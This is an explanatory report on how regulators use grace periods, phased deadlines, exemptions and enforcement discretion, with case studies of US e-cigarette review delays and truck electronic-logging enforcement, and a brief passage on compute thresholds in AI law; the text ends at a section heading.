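# Grace periods and phased enforcement in technology safety rules

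## How regulators delay, phase in and exempt, and why firms respond

Technology safety rules are legal requirements on firms whose products, plants or systems can harm people. They may limit car emissions, specify how companies must protect personal data, or require device makers to report security flaws. Few of them apply in full to every firm from the first day. Legislators and agencies often delay the start date, promise not to issue fines for a time, phase in the requirements, or exempt small firms.

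In 1970 the US Congress set exhaust limits for 1975-model cars that no carmaker could yet meet, because it wanted to force the industry to develop the technology. It also let manufacturers ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for a year, which one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the phrase in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), its ruling on the first such request. Several industries offer evidence on how concessions like this affect the harm a rule is meant to address and the conduct of the firms that receive them. Lawmakers now face the same question with artificial intelligence.

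### The devices

A *grace period* is a set time after a rule takes effect when breaches go unpunished or the rule does not yet apply. In 2025 the US government granted a conditional one for a new federal rule restricting transfers of Americans' bulk health, location, genomic and financial data to China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern". The rule took effect on 8 April, and three days later the Justice Department published a policy paper on enforcement, *Data Security Program* (2025). For 90 days, until 8 July, the department would not prioritise civil cases against anyone making good-faith efforts to comply. *Data Security Program* lists what might count as evidence of good faith: reviewing datasets, renegotiating contracts with vendors, and changing where staff work or what they do. The department could still punish crimes and egregious, wilful violations during this period.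 A company that made no effort to comply had no protection and risked a civil fine of $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

At least one firm used the 90 days of leniency to prepare. Bloomberg Government's *Rule Protecting Sensitive Data From Foreign Threats Takes Force* (2025), published the day the leniency ended, reported that the location-data firm Unacast had expanded its customer screening to check where a customer's employees were as well as who owned the business. This is Unacast's own account, and it doesn't show how many other firms did the same.

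The department's policy rested legally on *enforcement discretion*, an agency's choice not to pursue breaches of a rule that is in force. Discretion does not need an end date. The US Food and Drug Administration relied on it when it let e-cigarettes stay on sale without the authorisation that the law required. An *enforcement holiday* is broader, a temporary general suspension of enforcement, usually announced in advance. The EPA declared something close to one in March 2020, when it told companies that it would not normally seek penalties if the pandemic had prevented required monitoring and reporting.

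*Phased obligations* are duties that start on different dates for different firms, products or requirements. For example, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of devices and software, manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable. The Act also uses *grandfathering*, which keeps existing products, plants or systems under the old, looser rule. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a product that reached the market before the December 2027 date generally falls under the Act only if someone substantially modifies it later. The reporting duties are an exception and cover older products too.

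A *de minimis exemption* excludes firms or activities below a size, volume or risk threshold from a rule. For example, according to *How to Register Your Drone*, a page from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a drone of less than 250 grams needs no registration if its owner flies it for recreation. A *cure period* gives a firm the right to fix a breach within a set number of days and so avoid a penalty. It begins with a notice to that firm, not with the rule. California's first consumer privacy law allowed 30 days.

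These labels can hide whether the duties themselves start on time, which matters a good deal to firms. The EU's deforestation law requires businesses to show that goods on the EU market do not come from recently deforested land. When the Commission announced a second twelve-month postponement, some thirty companies and other organisations in the cocoa, coffee and palm oil trades objected. In a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published, they asked instead for a grace period of at least six months. A postponement spares firms the penalties but also delays the checks. Under a grace period, importers would have begun checking their supply chains at once and gained the practical experience that, the group argued, everybody lacked.

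### Why regulators make concessions

The usual argument for giving small firms more time or an exemption is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of their revenue. A compliance system that costs $200,000 to set up takes 20 percent of a year's revenue from a firm that earns $1 million and 0.2 percent from one that earns $100 million. American law addresses this concern in the U.S. Code's *Initial regulatory flexibility analysis*, a provision dating from 1980. It requires an agency that proposes a rule to describe the rule's impact on small entities and discuss alternatives, such as a different timetable or an exemption, though the agency need not adopt them.

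Small firms may not bear the heaviest compliance burden relative to their size. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2024), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used occupational data for 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance tasks. The average was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent, depending on how broadly they defined compliance. The share rose with firm size to a peak at around 500 employees, where it was about 47 percent greater than at the smallest firms and 18 percent greater than at the largest. They attribute this pattern to large firms spreading fixed costs by hiring specialists, and to many regulations already sparing small firms.

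So the smallest firms look lightly burdened partly because they have concessions, and the figures do not show what their burden would be without them. The study also does not separately measure the cost of setting up a compliance system, which is highest when a rule is new and a grace period would help. Still, the peak at 500 is a reason to question a policy that reserves all its relief for the smallest firms. A mid-sized firm that has outgrown the exemptions, but cannot yet spread the cost of specialists as a large one does, may need the time more.

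Two other reasons have nothing to do with size. First, technical standards arrive late. A firm can hardly design a product to a specification that does not exist, and the Commission's timetable for the Cyber Resilience Act has some standards arriving on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the act fully applies. Second, the regulator itself may not be ready. Packaging Europe reported that the Commission attributed the second delay of the deforestation law to "IT issues", so even a diligent importer might have had no reliable place to file its paperwork.

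### When waiting pays

The case against concessions begins with the harm that continues in the meantime. It also concerns what firms learn to expect, and a small model helps here. Suppose a rule starts in a year. A firm can prepare now, or it can hold off in the hope of an extension. Let *q* be the chance that the extension comes. If it does, a firm that held off saves an amount *s*: interest on the money, staff time for other work, perhaps a cheaper technology later. If the deadline holds, the firm must rush, and pays an extra *k* for overtime, scarce consultants, and sales or fines lost along the way. Waiting therefore pays when

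q × s > (1 − q) × k,

which is the same as q > k / (s + k). With s = 30 and k = 20, in whatever unit of money, the tipping point is 20 / 50, or 0.4. At q = 0.3 the firm can expect to gain 9 and lose 14 by waiting, so it prepares. At q = 0.5 it can expect to gain 15 and lose 10, and it waits.

This inequality leaves out the harm to people outside the firm, such as those who breathe the exhaust or whose data leaks, so a choice that is sensible for the firm can be bad overall.

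The regulator can influence each term. Heavier penalties for missing the date raise *k*, and at k = 45 the tipping point rises to 0.6. Partial duties during the delay lower *s*, and at s = 10, with *k* back at 20, waiting is the better choice only when *q* is above two-thirds. The Justice Department's good-faith condition also lowered *s*, since a firm that did nothing could not benefit from leniency. *q* is the hardest term to control because it is a belief about the regulator's future conduct, which firms base on its past conduct. Elections also affect *q*. After the change of administration in January 2017, US agencies delayed the start of dozens of finished rules. Each firm that waits also makes waiting safer for the others, because an agency that finds half an industry unprepared a month before the deadline has a strong reason to extend it.

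The best evidence that firms behave this way comes from coal-fired power plants. In 2005 the EPA announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would tighten limits on sulphur dioxide in the eastern United States from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas challenged their inclusion in court, so plants there were less sure than plants elsewhere that the rule would apply to them. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) compared the two groups. Plants in the three states were less likely to install scrubbers, an expensive investment that a firm cannot reverse, and more likely to buy emission permits or cleaner coal, which kept their options open. After the court ruled in 2008 that Florida and Texas had to comply, many plants there turned to scrubbers. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), found that plants with the lower chance of regulation cut their pollution by 13 percent less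 on average, and that the delay in efficient investment added $124 million to compliance costs. The 2017 draft had put that cost at $252 million, so the dollar figure is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

Dorsey's method, *difference-in-differences*, recurs in the study of concessions. It compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 70 at the plants facing uncertainty and from 100 to 60 at the others. Fuel prices or new technology may have lowered emissions everywhere, so the fall of 30 alone does not show the effect of uncertainty. The method estimates that effect as the gap of 10 between the two falls. It assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the uncertainty, which nobody can observe directly. Dorsey checked that plants in the three states had not behaved differently under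 earlier pollution rules, and looked separately at companies that owned plants in both groups. Other lawsuits against the rule were running at the same time, and he concedes that he cannot rule out their influence with certainty.

A lawsuit with an uncertain outcome differs somewhat from an extension, but in both cases the firm must decide whether to spend now on a duty that may take effect late or never.

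Delay also favours firms that did not prepare. In the example above, a firm that prepared on schedule is 30 worse off than its idle rival once the extension comes, and it will remember that before the next deadline. ESG Today's *Nestlé, Mars Warn that Delaying EU Deforestation Law Would Create Uncertainty, Disengagement* covers a joint letter in which Nestlé, Mars Wrigley, Ferrero and other companies said that further delay would punish firms that had already invested and reward laggards. The companies had an interest in saying so, but it is the interest that the model predicts. By September 2026 the postponements seemed to be over. Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, reported from a briefing for Australian exporters that the law would go ahead on 1 January 2027.

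American car emissions rules have the longest record of successive delays. In 1972 the industry asked for the limits to be suspended, and the Nixon administration refused. Ford had already begun to use the catalytic converter, but in 1973 the appeals court sided with the manufacturers because it doubted that other firms could meet the limits. Legal Planet's *The Car Industry's Rollback Effort* (2017) dates the start of a long series of delays to that ruling. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, then allowed an extra year but set interim standards, a way of lowering *s*. Time magazine reported environmentalists' fear that Detroit would otherwise "stall endlessly". Manufacturers later received another one-year extension for 1977 models. Time's *The Catalyst Backfires* put the cost of meeting the full standard at $445 a car.

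In 2026 the EPA proposed another delay, moving a newer set of car standards from model year 2027 to 2029. The change is projected to save carmakers and buyers more than $1.7 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *EPA Gives Gas Cars More Time Before Tougher Emissions Rules Hit*. That saving is *s* for a whole market. The sequence of extensions does not prove that each one caused the next. For the 1977 models, for example, the EPA gave a technical reason involving the catalytic converter. Even so, a carmaker that set its *q* from this record would not set it low.

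### Staying below the line

Exemptions create a different incentive, because a firm can choose to stay below the threshold. If a company just under a size limit would gain $0.6 million a year by growing past it, but would then take on a duty costing $1 million a year, it is $0.4 million a year better off staying small. The economy loses the growth, and the public gains no protection because the company never takes on the duty. If the duty instead came in two steps costing $0.5 million a year each, with the second applying only at a much larger size, the same company would grow and accept the first step.

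When many firms make this choice, they cluster just below the threshold, which economists call *bunching*. At 50 employees, a French firm must create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report more to the labour ministry, and an unusually large number of firms have 49. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) modelled the decision much as in the example above. The marginal manager earns the same profit at 49 employees as at the firm's best larger size, after paying a fixed cost and a higher cost for every worker. From the excess of firms just below 50 and the shortage above it, they estimated that the duties act like a 2.3 percent tax on labour and cost France 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These large estimates depend on the model, which treats the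 duties purely as a tax and leaves out any benefit to workers, such as from a safety committee. Small American public companies have also bunched below the threshold for a stricter audit.

Products also bunch just below thresholds. The drone maker DJI sells models that weigh slightly under 249 grams, and describes the regulators' limit as a challenge that it took up. Popular Science's *The DJI Mavic Mini is a serious camera drone* called the weight of one such model "no coincidence". This bunching may be harmless or even good, because the American committee that proposed the 250-gram line in 2015 worked from kinetic energy and terminal velocity, and a lighter drone is less dangerous when it falls on someone. A French firm, by contrast, does not become safer by stopping at 49 employees. The effect of bunching therefore depends largely on whether the threshold measures the danger itself or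 only something that tends to accompany it.

AI law has the same difficulty. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called *parameters* or weights, that a developer adjusts by training on data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and some laws set thresholds by it. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Fine-tuning* is further training on new data to change what an existing model does, and it usually needs far less compute than the original training. The firm that trained the original model is the *upstream developer*, and a firm that modifies it or builds on it is a *downstream developer*. A downstream developer with very few staff and very little compute can still have a very capable model. The EU has combined a compute threshold with staged deadlines, some of which it has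 already postponed.

### The choice of cases

Seven older cases supply most of the evidence on the effects of concessions: e-cigarettes, electronic logs in trucks, trucks that combine new bodies with old engines, the relaxation of American pollution enforcement in 2020, privacy law, company audits, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Each has a documented concession and at least some data on what followed. This criterion biases the sample, because researchers have little reason to collect data on a grace period that ended quietly, with every firm ready and nobody hurt. The seven cases therefore cannot show how often concessions go wrong. They are better evidence of how concessions go wrong and of which conditions kept firms working towards the deadline.

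## E-cigarettes and the US Food and Drug Administration, 2016 to 2026

From 2016 the FDA let e-cigarettes stay on sale without the review the law required, at first for a fixed period and then with no end date for products under review. Teenage vaping rose steeply in the same years. The FDA's critics have understated how hard it is to establish whether the leniency caused the rise.

### A deadline that kept moving

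The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires *premarket review*. A company needs the FDA's authorisation before it sells any tobacco product that was not on the American market on 15 February 2007. For an e-cigarette, the company must normally submit a full application showing that the product's sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that the product will help tobacco users to stop against the chance that non-users, many of them teenagers, will start. The Act gives the agency 180 days to decide.

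Congress applied the Tobacco Control Act at once to cigarettes and three other kinds of tobacco, and let the FDA add more by regulation. In May 2016 the agency added e-cigarettes, cigars, pipe tobacco and hookah, about 25,000 products in all. Congress had written a grace period for the original four kinds but none for later additions. According to the government, the newly regulated products already on sale became illegal when the rule took effect on 8 August.

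The FDA responded by using its enforcement discretion to give manufacturers temporary grace periods. *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland struck down the last version of this policy, describes them. They covered only products already on sale on 8 August 2016. Manufacturers had 12 months to request an exemption for a minor change to a legal product, 18 months to report that a product was substantially equivalent to an older one, and 24 months to file a full application. Their products could then stay on sale for another 12 months during review. The agency set end dates because it had concluded that indefinite leniency "could put youth and young adults at risk".

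In May 2017 the FDA extended the filing deadlines by three months. In August it issued guidance, without inviting public comment, that moved the deadlines to 2022 for e-cigarettes and 2021 for cigars and other products that burn. It also dropped the 12-month limit on review, so a product with a pending application could stay on sale until the FDA decided. The agency said the industry needed more time. It planned to use the delay to write rules on what an application should contain.

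| Decision | Last date for a full e-cigarette application | Time on sale during review |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of May 2016 | 8 August 2018 | 12 months |
| Extension of May 2017 | 8 November 2018 | 12 months |
| Guidance of August 2017 | 2022 | No limit |
| Court orders of 2019 and 2020 | 9 September 2020 | Up to 12 months |

Manufacturers deciding whether to start their applications had now seen two extensions in four months. After the second, waiting carried almost no risk, because applications were not due for about five years and filing one would then protect the product until the FDA finished its review.

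### Teenage vaping before, during and after

The National Youth Tobacco Survey is an annual survey of middle- and high-school students that defines current e-cigarette use as any vaping in the past 30 days. The share of high-school students who were current users fell from 16.0 percent in 2015 to 11.3 percent in 2016, and was 11.7 percent in 2017. In 2018 it rose by more than 75 percent, to 20.8 percent, and use among middle-school students rose by nearly 50 percent. In October 2018 the health secretary, Alex Azar, and the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, called this an epidemic in the *Washington Post*. The high-school share reached 27.5 percent in 2019 and then fell to 19.6 percent in 2020.

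Youth vaping has kept falling since the pandemic. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) analyses the latest survey release, which covers 23,630 students questioned between January and April 2025. It puts current e-cigarette use at 7.1 percent in high schools and 2.6 percent in middle schools, or about 1.44 million students, compared with 3.6 million in 2020. Only 36 percent of the schools approached took part. If schools with a serious vaping problem were more likely to refuse, the true figure is higher, and statistical weighting can only partly correct for that.

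Even critics of the FDA accept that youth use is declining. Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking group that has sued the agency twice over its leniency, reports the decline as progress in *New Federal Study Highlights Progress on Youth E-Cigarette Use* (2026). In *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA’s permissive policy* (2026), the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz also noted that overall youth tobacco use was still going down.

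### The 2019 ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics, several other health organisations and five paediatricians sued in March 2018. Judge Paul Grimm ruled for them on 15 May 2019.

The FDA's main defence was *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and it had refused. The Court held that judges should normally leave such refusals alone, because an agency is better placed to decide whether pursuing a violation is worth its limited staff time and whether it would win.

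Grimm held that this reasoning protects decisions about particular violations, and that the FDA had not made any. For every newly covered product then on sale, the agency had suspended for years a review that the Act says "shall" end within 180 days of an application. *Chaney* lets courts intervene when a policy is so extreme that the agency has abdicated its duties, and Grimm found that this policy was that extreme. He compared it to an announcement that nobody would be indicted for a certain crime for a period of time.

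The government argued that the grace period for the original four products showed that a similar one for later products was sensible. Grimm took the opposite view, since courts generally presume that Congress acts deliberately when it puts a provision in one part of a law and omits it from another. Finally, he found that the guidance changed the statutory timetable so much that it amounted to a new rule, and that the FDA should have invited public comment before issuing it.

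None of this made grace periods unlawful in general. Both sides accepted that the FDA had some discretion to allow one, and the health groups had said so in their comments on the 2016 rule. They challenged a delay that was several times longer than that rule's dated schedule and had no end date for its review stage, but not the schedule itself.

The parties then argued over a new deadline. The plaintiffs asked for 120 days, according to *Federal Court Should Not Allow Further Delays in FDA Review of E-Cigarettes* (2019), a press release from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The government replied that the court had no power to set a deadline but that, if it set one, manufacturers would need at least ten months to apply and the FDA another year for review. In July 2019 Grimm set a deadline of May 2020, about ten months away, and later moved it to 9 September 2020. Products with timely applications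 could stay on sale for up to a year from filing.

### Late applications and small shops

Manufacturers applied once they faced a fixed deadline. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Opposition to SBA Advocacy Office Request for Extension of Court-Ordered One-Year Limit* (2021) quotes the FDA as reporting that most of the timely applications arrived very close to that deadline. The FDA has since denied applications for millions of products. The number is so high because each combination of flavour and nicotine strength counts as a separate product. The 2016 figure of 25,000 greatly understated the work to come.

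The academy blamed the manufacturers for the late rush, quoting Grimm's 2019 order, which described "purposeful avoidance" of the requirements and "a shockingly low rate of filings". The model of waiting predicts this behaviour when firms have watched a deadline slip. But firms leave applications to the last month under any deadline, and these firms had another excuse. The FDA had meant to use the delay to write its rules on applications, but it issued the final rule on their format and content in October 2021, more than a year after the applications were due. Gottlieb had told manufacturers in 2018 that ignorance was no excuse because they could call the agency. That was probably fair to large tobacco companies, but a shop that mixed its own flavoured liquids also counted in law as a manufacturer, and it was less likely to be able to produce adequate health studies after a phone call.

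In 2021 the Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, wanted the FDA to ask the court to extend the one-year review period. The FDA would not finish by 9 September 2021, and many small businesses would have to withdraw their products or risk enforcement. The office also objected to the FDA's practice of reviewing the products with the largest market share first. This order made sense for public health because the best-selling products reach the most teenagers, but it meant that a small shop could file on time and still lose its protection while waiting for review.

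The American Academy of Pediatrics and five other health groups opposed the request. They argued that manufacturers had known since May 2016 that they would have to apply, and could reasonably have relied on the 2022 date for at most one year, from August 2017 to September 2018. They also cited evidence that small shops were part of the problem. In a 2019 study of California retailers, 44.7 percent of tobacco and vape shops sold e-cigarettes to underage buyers, a higher share than for any other type of shop. This matters for any exemption based on size, because a vape shop's revenue indicates how hard it would find the paperwork but is a poor guide to the danger its sales pose to teenagers.

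### Whether the delay caused the surge

Grimm was cautious about causation, writing that the delay had "arguably" given manufacturers time to attract young users and get them addicted. The academy's 2021 letter quotes this sentence without "arguably" and describes it as a finding of "a direct connection". Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from the later lawsuit, states that the 2017 guidance contributed to the epidemic, "as the FDA Commissioner who had issued the guidance acknowledged". The phrases it quotes from Gottlieb, such as "mounting public health crisis", describe the size of the rise without stating its cause.

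The dates make it hard to argue that the August 2017 guidance directly caused the 75 percent rise in student vaping, which was public by October 2018. Even without the guidance, full applications were not due until 8 November 2018, and products with applications could have stayed on sale for another year. The products students were vaping at the time of the survey would therefore have been allowed to stay on sale under the older schedule too. At most, the long deferral could have contributed by leading manufacturers to expect more time on the market, giving them more reason to spend on new flavours and marketing.

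The further rise in 2019 is a better candidate. By then, under the older schedule, companies that had not applied would have lost their protection, while those that had applied would have kept it until November 2019. Much therefore depends on how many would have applied and whether the FDA would have acted against the rest.

The case is stronger if the comparison is with no leniency at all. Had the FDA enforced the law from August 2016, no e-cigarette could have stayed on sale without authorisation, including Juul, which launched in 2015 and was at the centre of the surge. But that would have taken all e-cigarettes off the market at once, and the health groups that later sued had themselves accepted a compliance period.

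The FDA's leniency was necessary for Juul's success but does not fully explain it, since thousands of other e-cigarettes had the same legal protection and did not become as popular. Juul's small device looked like a USB stick and delivered a high dose of nicotine without much harshness, and the company sold sweet flavours and promoted them on social media. *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the products as ubiquitous in American schools from about 2017.

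A cleaner test would need a comparison group, as in Dorsey's study of power plants, but there is no obvious one. The policy applied to the whole country at once, so no states were without it. The leniency never covered products launched after 8 August 2016, but many of them were sold illegally, so they don't provide a comparison either. The national survey shows that vaping surged during the delay, but not how much smaller the surge would have been with a shorter delay.

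Adults may have gained from the delay. Perrone notes that most health researchers agree that e-cigarettes are much less harmful than cigarettes, and smokers could switch to them in 2017 because they were still on sale. In 2018, Azar and Gottlieb called e-cigarettes a possible "off-ramp" for smokers. The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because the delay also postponed the evidence. Without the delay, manufacturers would have had to submit studies of their products' effects sooner, and the FDA publishes much of what it learns when it authorises a product. The American Cancer Society's advocacy arm told the court that it lacked this information about Juul.

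Adults who wanted to quit smoking may not have needed the flavours that teenagers liked. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised four e-cigarettes made by Glas, including the first fruit-flavoured ones. According to a later agency memo, covered in ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), the fruit flavours were not significantly better than tobacco flavour for adult smokers. If this holds for other brands, the FDA could have acted earlier against sweet flavours with little harm to smokers.

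### Products that never had a grace period

The vapes most popular among students today fall outside the dispute over the 2017 delay, because any e-cigarette launched after 8 August 2016 needed authorisation from its first day on sale. Among students who vaped in the 2025 survey, 66 percent mostly used disposable devices and 89 percent used flavours other than tobacco. Geek Bar, a Chinese brand, had been used by 64 percent, and Vuse, which belongs to the American tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, by 16 percent. By some estimates, Chinese disposables make up 80 percent of American e-cigarette sales.

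The FDA's choice of targets may have helped disposable e-cigarettes. In 2020 it announced that it would concentrate on flavoured products that use cartridges, on companies that failed to keep their products from minors, and on marketing aimed at minors. Disposables have no cartridge, so the first priority did not cover them, although the risk lay mostly in the flavour and the nicotine. The agency later observed a ten-fold increase in the use of flavoured disposables among high-school students, and concluded that teenagers had moved to whichever type still offered the flavours. Perrone attributes the opening for disposables to Juul's withdrawal of its own flavoured products, so the FDA's priorities may be only partly responsible.

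Some manufacturers had switched to synthetic nicotine, which they said put them outside the FDA's authority. In 2022 Congress brought these products under that authority, with a much shorter grace period than the FDA had allowed in its 2017 guidance. Products already on sale could stay for 30 days after the law took effect, or 90 days if the manufacturer applied in time. From 13 July 2022 any of them without authorisation was illegal, even if the FDA had not yet ruled on its application. This approach was almost the opposite of the 2017 guidance, but unauthorised vapes were still widely sold in American shops. A firm deciding whether to comply has to guess whether the deadline will move and whether anyone will enforce it, and small importers of disposable vapes often faced no enforcement.

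Enforcement has since become tougher and less predictable. The Trump administration has stepped up action against unauthorised e-cigarettes, according to Rowe (2026), in *Senate Republicans urge Trump to press Xi over illicit Chinese vapes*. Authorities found a factory making illegal vapes inside the United States in October 2026, and AsiaOne's *Authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes in the US* (2026) described it as a sign that Chinese manufacturers were adapting to the crackdown on imports. Raw Story's *Father-son Trump insiders tied to White House release* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that in late August the White House had told officials to release tens of millions of dollars' worth of impounded vapes for sale. The order reportedly followed private conversations with a political adviser to the president and the adviser's son, a lobbyist. The shipment consisted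 of Geek Bars, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump White House Reportedly Ordered Release of Detained Chinese Vapes* (2026).

### The May 2026 guidance

On 8 May 2026 the FDA returned to a formal policy of leniency. Under new guidance, it generally does not intend to prioritise action against an unauthorised e-cigarette or nicotine pouch (a small sachet held in the mouth) if the manufacturer has a pending application that the FDA has accepted and filed. Such an application has passed checks of its format and completeness. For flavours other than tobacco, the FDA must also have determined that the application contains the data needed to judge the product. The agency may still act against products that resemble toys, feature cartoon-like characters, contain unusually high levels of nicotine or lack child-resistant packaging. It promised to publish a list of the products that qualify.

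The FDA justified the policy by saying that its resources are limited and that applications with this kind of data are more likely to contain what it needs for a decision, so it would rather pursue companies that never filed a proper application. It also described the policy as part of "an orderly shift toward a regulated market", in which products with evidence behind them replace illegal ones. A health department spokesman added that the approach would better protect young people while supporting alternatives for adult smokers. Juul's vice-president told Perrone that flavoured vapes are already on sale, and that the choice is whether regulated companies or smugglers sell them.

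The new guidance gives companies better incentives than the 2017 guidance, which protected those that had done nothing, because it requires a substantial application first. It is looser in other respects. A company can launch a product that has never been on the market, with no cut-off like that of August 2016, and keep selling it for as long as the review lasts. The guidance also reduces the pressure on the FDA to finish reviews. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) reported a huge backlog and routine breaches of the 180-day limit, which the agency hoped to address with simpler applications.

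The FDA's guidance seems likely to help large firms, although concessions usually aim to help small ones. Few applications reach the FDA's scientific review, because they need detailed data on smokers who switch. Brian King, a former head of the FDA's tobacco centre, told Perrone that the larger tobacco companies would benefit because they have the resources to reach that stage. King now works for the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against the guidance, but a lobbyist for smaller vaping companies expressed a similar fear. Small firms have had more success in court. In June 2026 a Florida judge ruled that the FDA could not stop the sale of one brand of synthetic nicotine pouches. According to Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*, the agency had probably acted illegally by imposing costly tests without analysing the effect on small businesses, which American law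 has required since 1980.

### Whether open-ended leniency is lawful

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued the FDA on 14 July 2026, in the same federal district where Grimm had ruled. Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026) reported that a paediatrician and a parent had joined them. The plaintiffs mainly argue that the FDA has again replaced review before sale with review afterwards, a change that only Congress may make. They also object that the agency again skipped public comment and did not explain why it had changed its position.

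The FDA's earlier statements give critics of the new policy much to cite. In June 2022 a trade association asked for almost the same policy for some synthetic-nicotine liquids. The agency refused in February 2023, citing Grimm's ruling and saying that to permit such sales was "outside of its statutory authority". In March 2026 the acting head of its tobacco centre warned that a public list of products with pending applications could help to sell products that no scientist had reviewed. That same month, the FDA stated in draft guidance that it had never seen enough evidence of benefit to outweigh the risk to young people from flavours that appeal to them strongly. Two staff members told Perrone that some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the new policy only the night before its publication.

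In *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit* (2026), the lawyer Peter Dickos set out the likely arguments on both sides. The government can argue that this policy is narrower than the one Grimm struck down, since it covers only products whose applications have passed the early checks, and that the FDA has kept the right to act in any particular case. The plaintiffs can point to a 2020 Supreme Court decision on the immigration programme for people who arrived in the United States as children. The Court held that judges could review that programme because it went beyond passive non-enforcement. People applied, officials assessed them, and successful applicants received a formal notice. The FDA's list could work similarly if manufacturers contact the agency, supply details and then see their products on a government web page.

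Dickos expects the result to depend on how closely the court thinks the policy resembles the 2017 one. Grimm's ruling does not bind other judges, even in Maryland. The government may also argue that the health groups have no right to sue, because the Supreme Court tightened the test for organisations in 2024. That is probably why the plaintiffs include two individuals. Dickos thinks a court that agrees to review the policy will probably strike it down. In 2020, however, another federal court reviewed an FDA enforcement policy on homeopathic products and let it stand.

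The maker of Naked 100 flavoured liquids asked to join the case in defence of the guidance because it might otherwise have to take its products off the shelves, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds, by contrast, are challenging the authorisation requirement itself. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports their complaint that the FDA misses its legal deadline by years while illegal Chinese products flood the market.

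The FDA can also lose in court when it is strict. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against its repeated refusals of flavoured e-cigarettes. Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* reported that the court treated the refusals as an unwritten rule adopted without public comment. The decision affected more than 1.2 million products, according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026). Other agencies face similar limits on general promises of leniency. In 2018 the EPA withdrew such a promise on truck emissions within weeks.

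The effect of the 2026 guidance on teenagers can't be measured yet, because the latest survey took place a year before it. The low rate of teenage vaping in 2025 is somewhat reassuring, particularly because illegal flavoured products were easy to buy then. But teenage vaping had also fallen just before the surge of 2018. If the FDA loses the case, it can still decline to pursue individual products, but it would have to do so without publishing a list that retailers would treat as permission to sell.

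## Electronic logs in trucks: a soft start followed by strict enforcement

When American trucks had to switch from paper to electronic logs, the regulator set one date for the requirement and a later one for the heaviest penalties. It kept to both, whereas the FDA kept moving its deadline for e-cigarettes. Drivers then broke the limits on their working hours much less often. But crashes did not clearly fall, and drivers at the smallest firms were cited more often for speeding and other dangerous driving.

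### The rule and its timetable

A truck driver in the United States may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and must then take 10 hours off. Federal limits on driving hours date back to 1938 and aim to keep exhausted drivers off the road. For decades drivers recorded their own hours on paper, and falsified the records so easily that the industry called them "joke books" (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, 2020, *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers*). An electronic logging device connects to the truck's engine and records when the truck moves, how far it goes and how long the engine runs. Drivers can make limited edits, but the original record remains.

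Congress ordered the switch to electronic logs in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, issued the final rule in December 2015. FMCSA (2015) forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The agency put the annual cost at about $1.8 billion and the benefits at $3 billion, of which $2.4 billion came from saved paperwork. It valued the prevented crashes at $572 million, less than a third of the cost, so by its own estimates the benefits exceeded the cost only because of the paperwork savings.

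Trucking companies (carriers) had two years to prepare before the rule requiring electronic logging devices took effect on 18 December 2017. For the next 15 weeks, a carrier without a device risked a fine, but some states let their inspectors decide whether to enforce the rule. From 1 April 2018, enforcement was strict. Inspectors could order a truck without a device off the road, and violations counted against the carrier's federal safety score. Shippers and insurers look at those scores, so a carrier with a bad one can lose business.

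The rule exempted drivers who needed a logbook on no more than 8 days in any 30, drivers who were delivering the vehicle they drove, and drivers of trucks older than model year 2000. These drivers still had to keep paper logs. None of the exemptions depended on company size, so a driver who owned a single truck faced the same deadline as a fleet of thousands. Carriers that already used an older type of automatic recorder could keep it for two more years, until December 2019.

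### Who installed early and who waited

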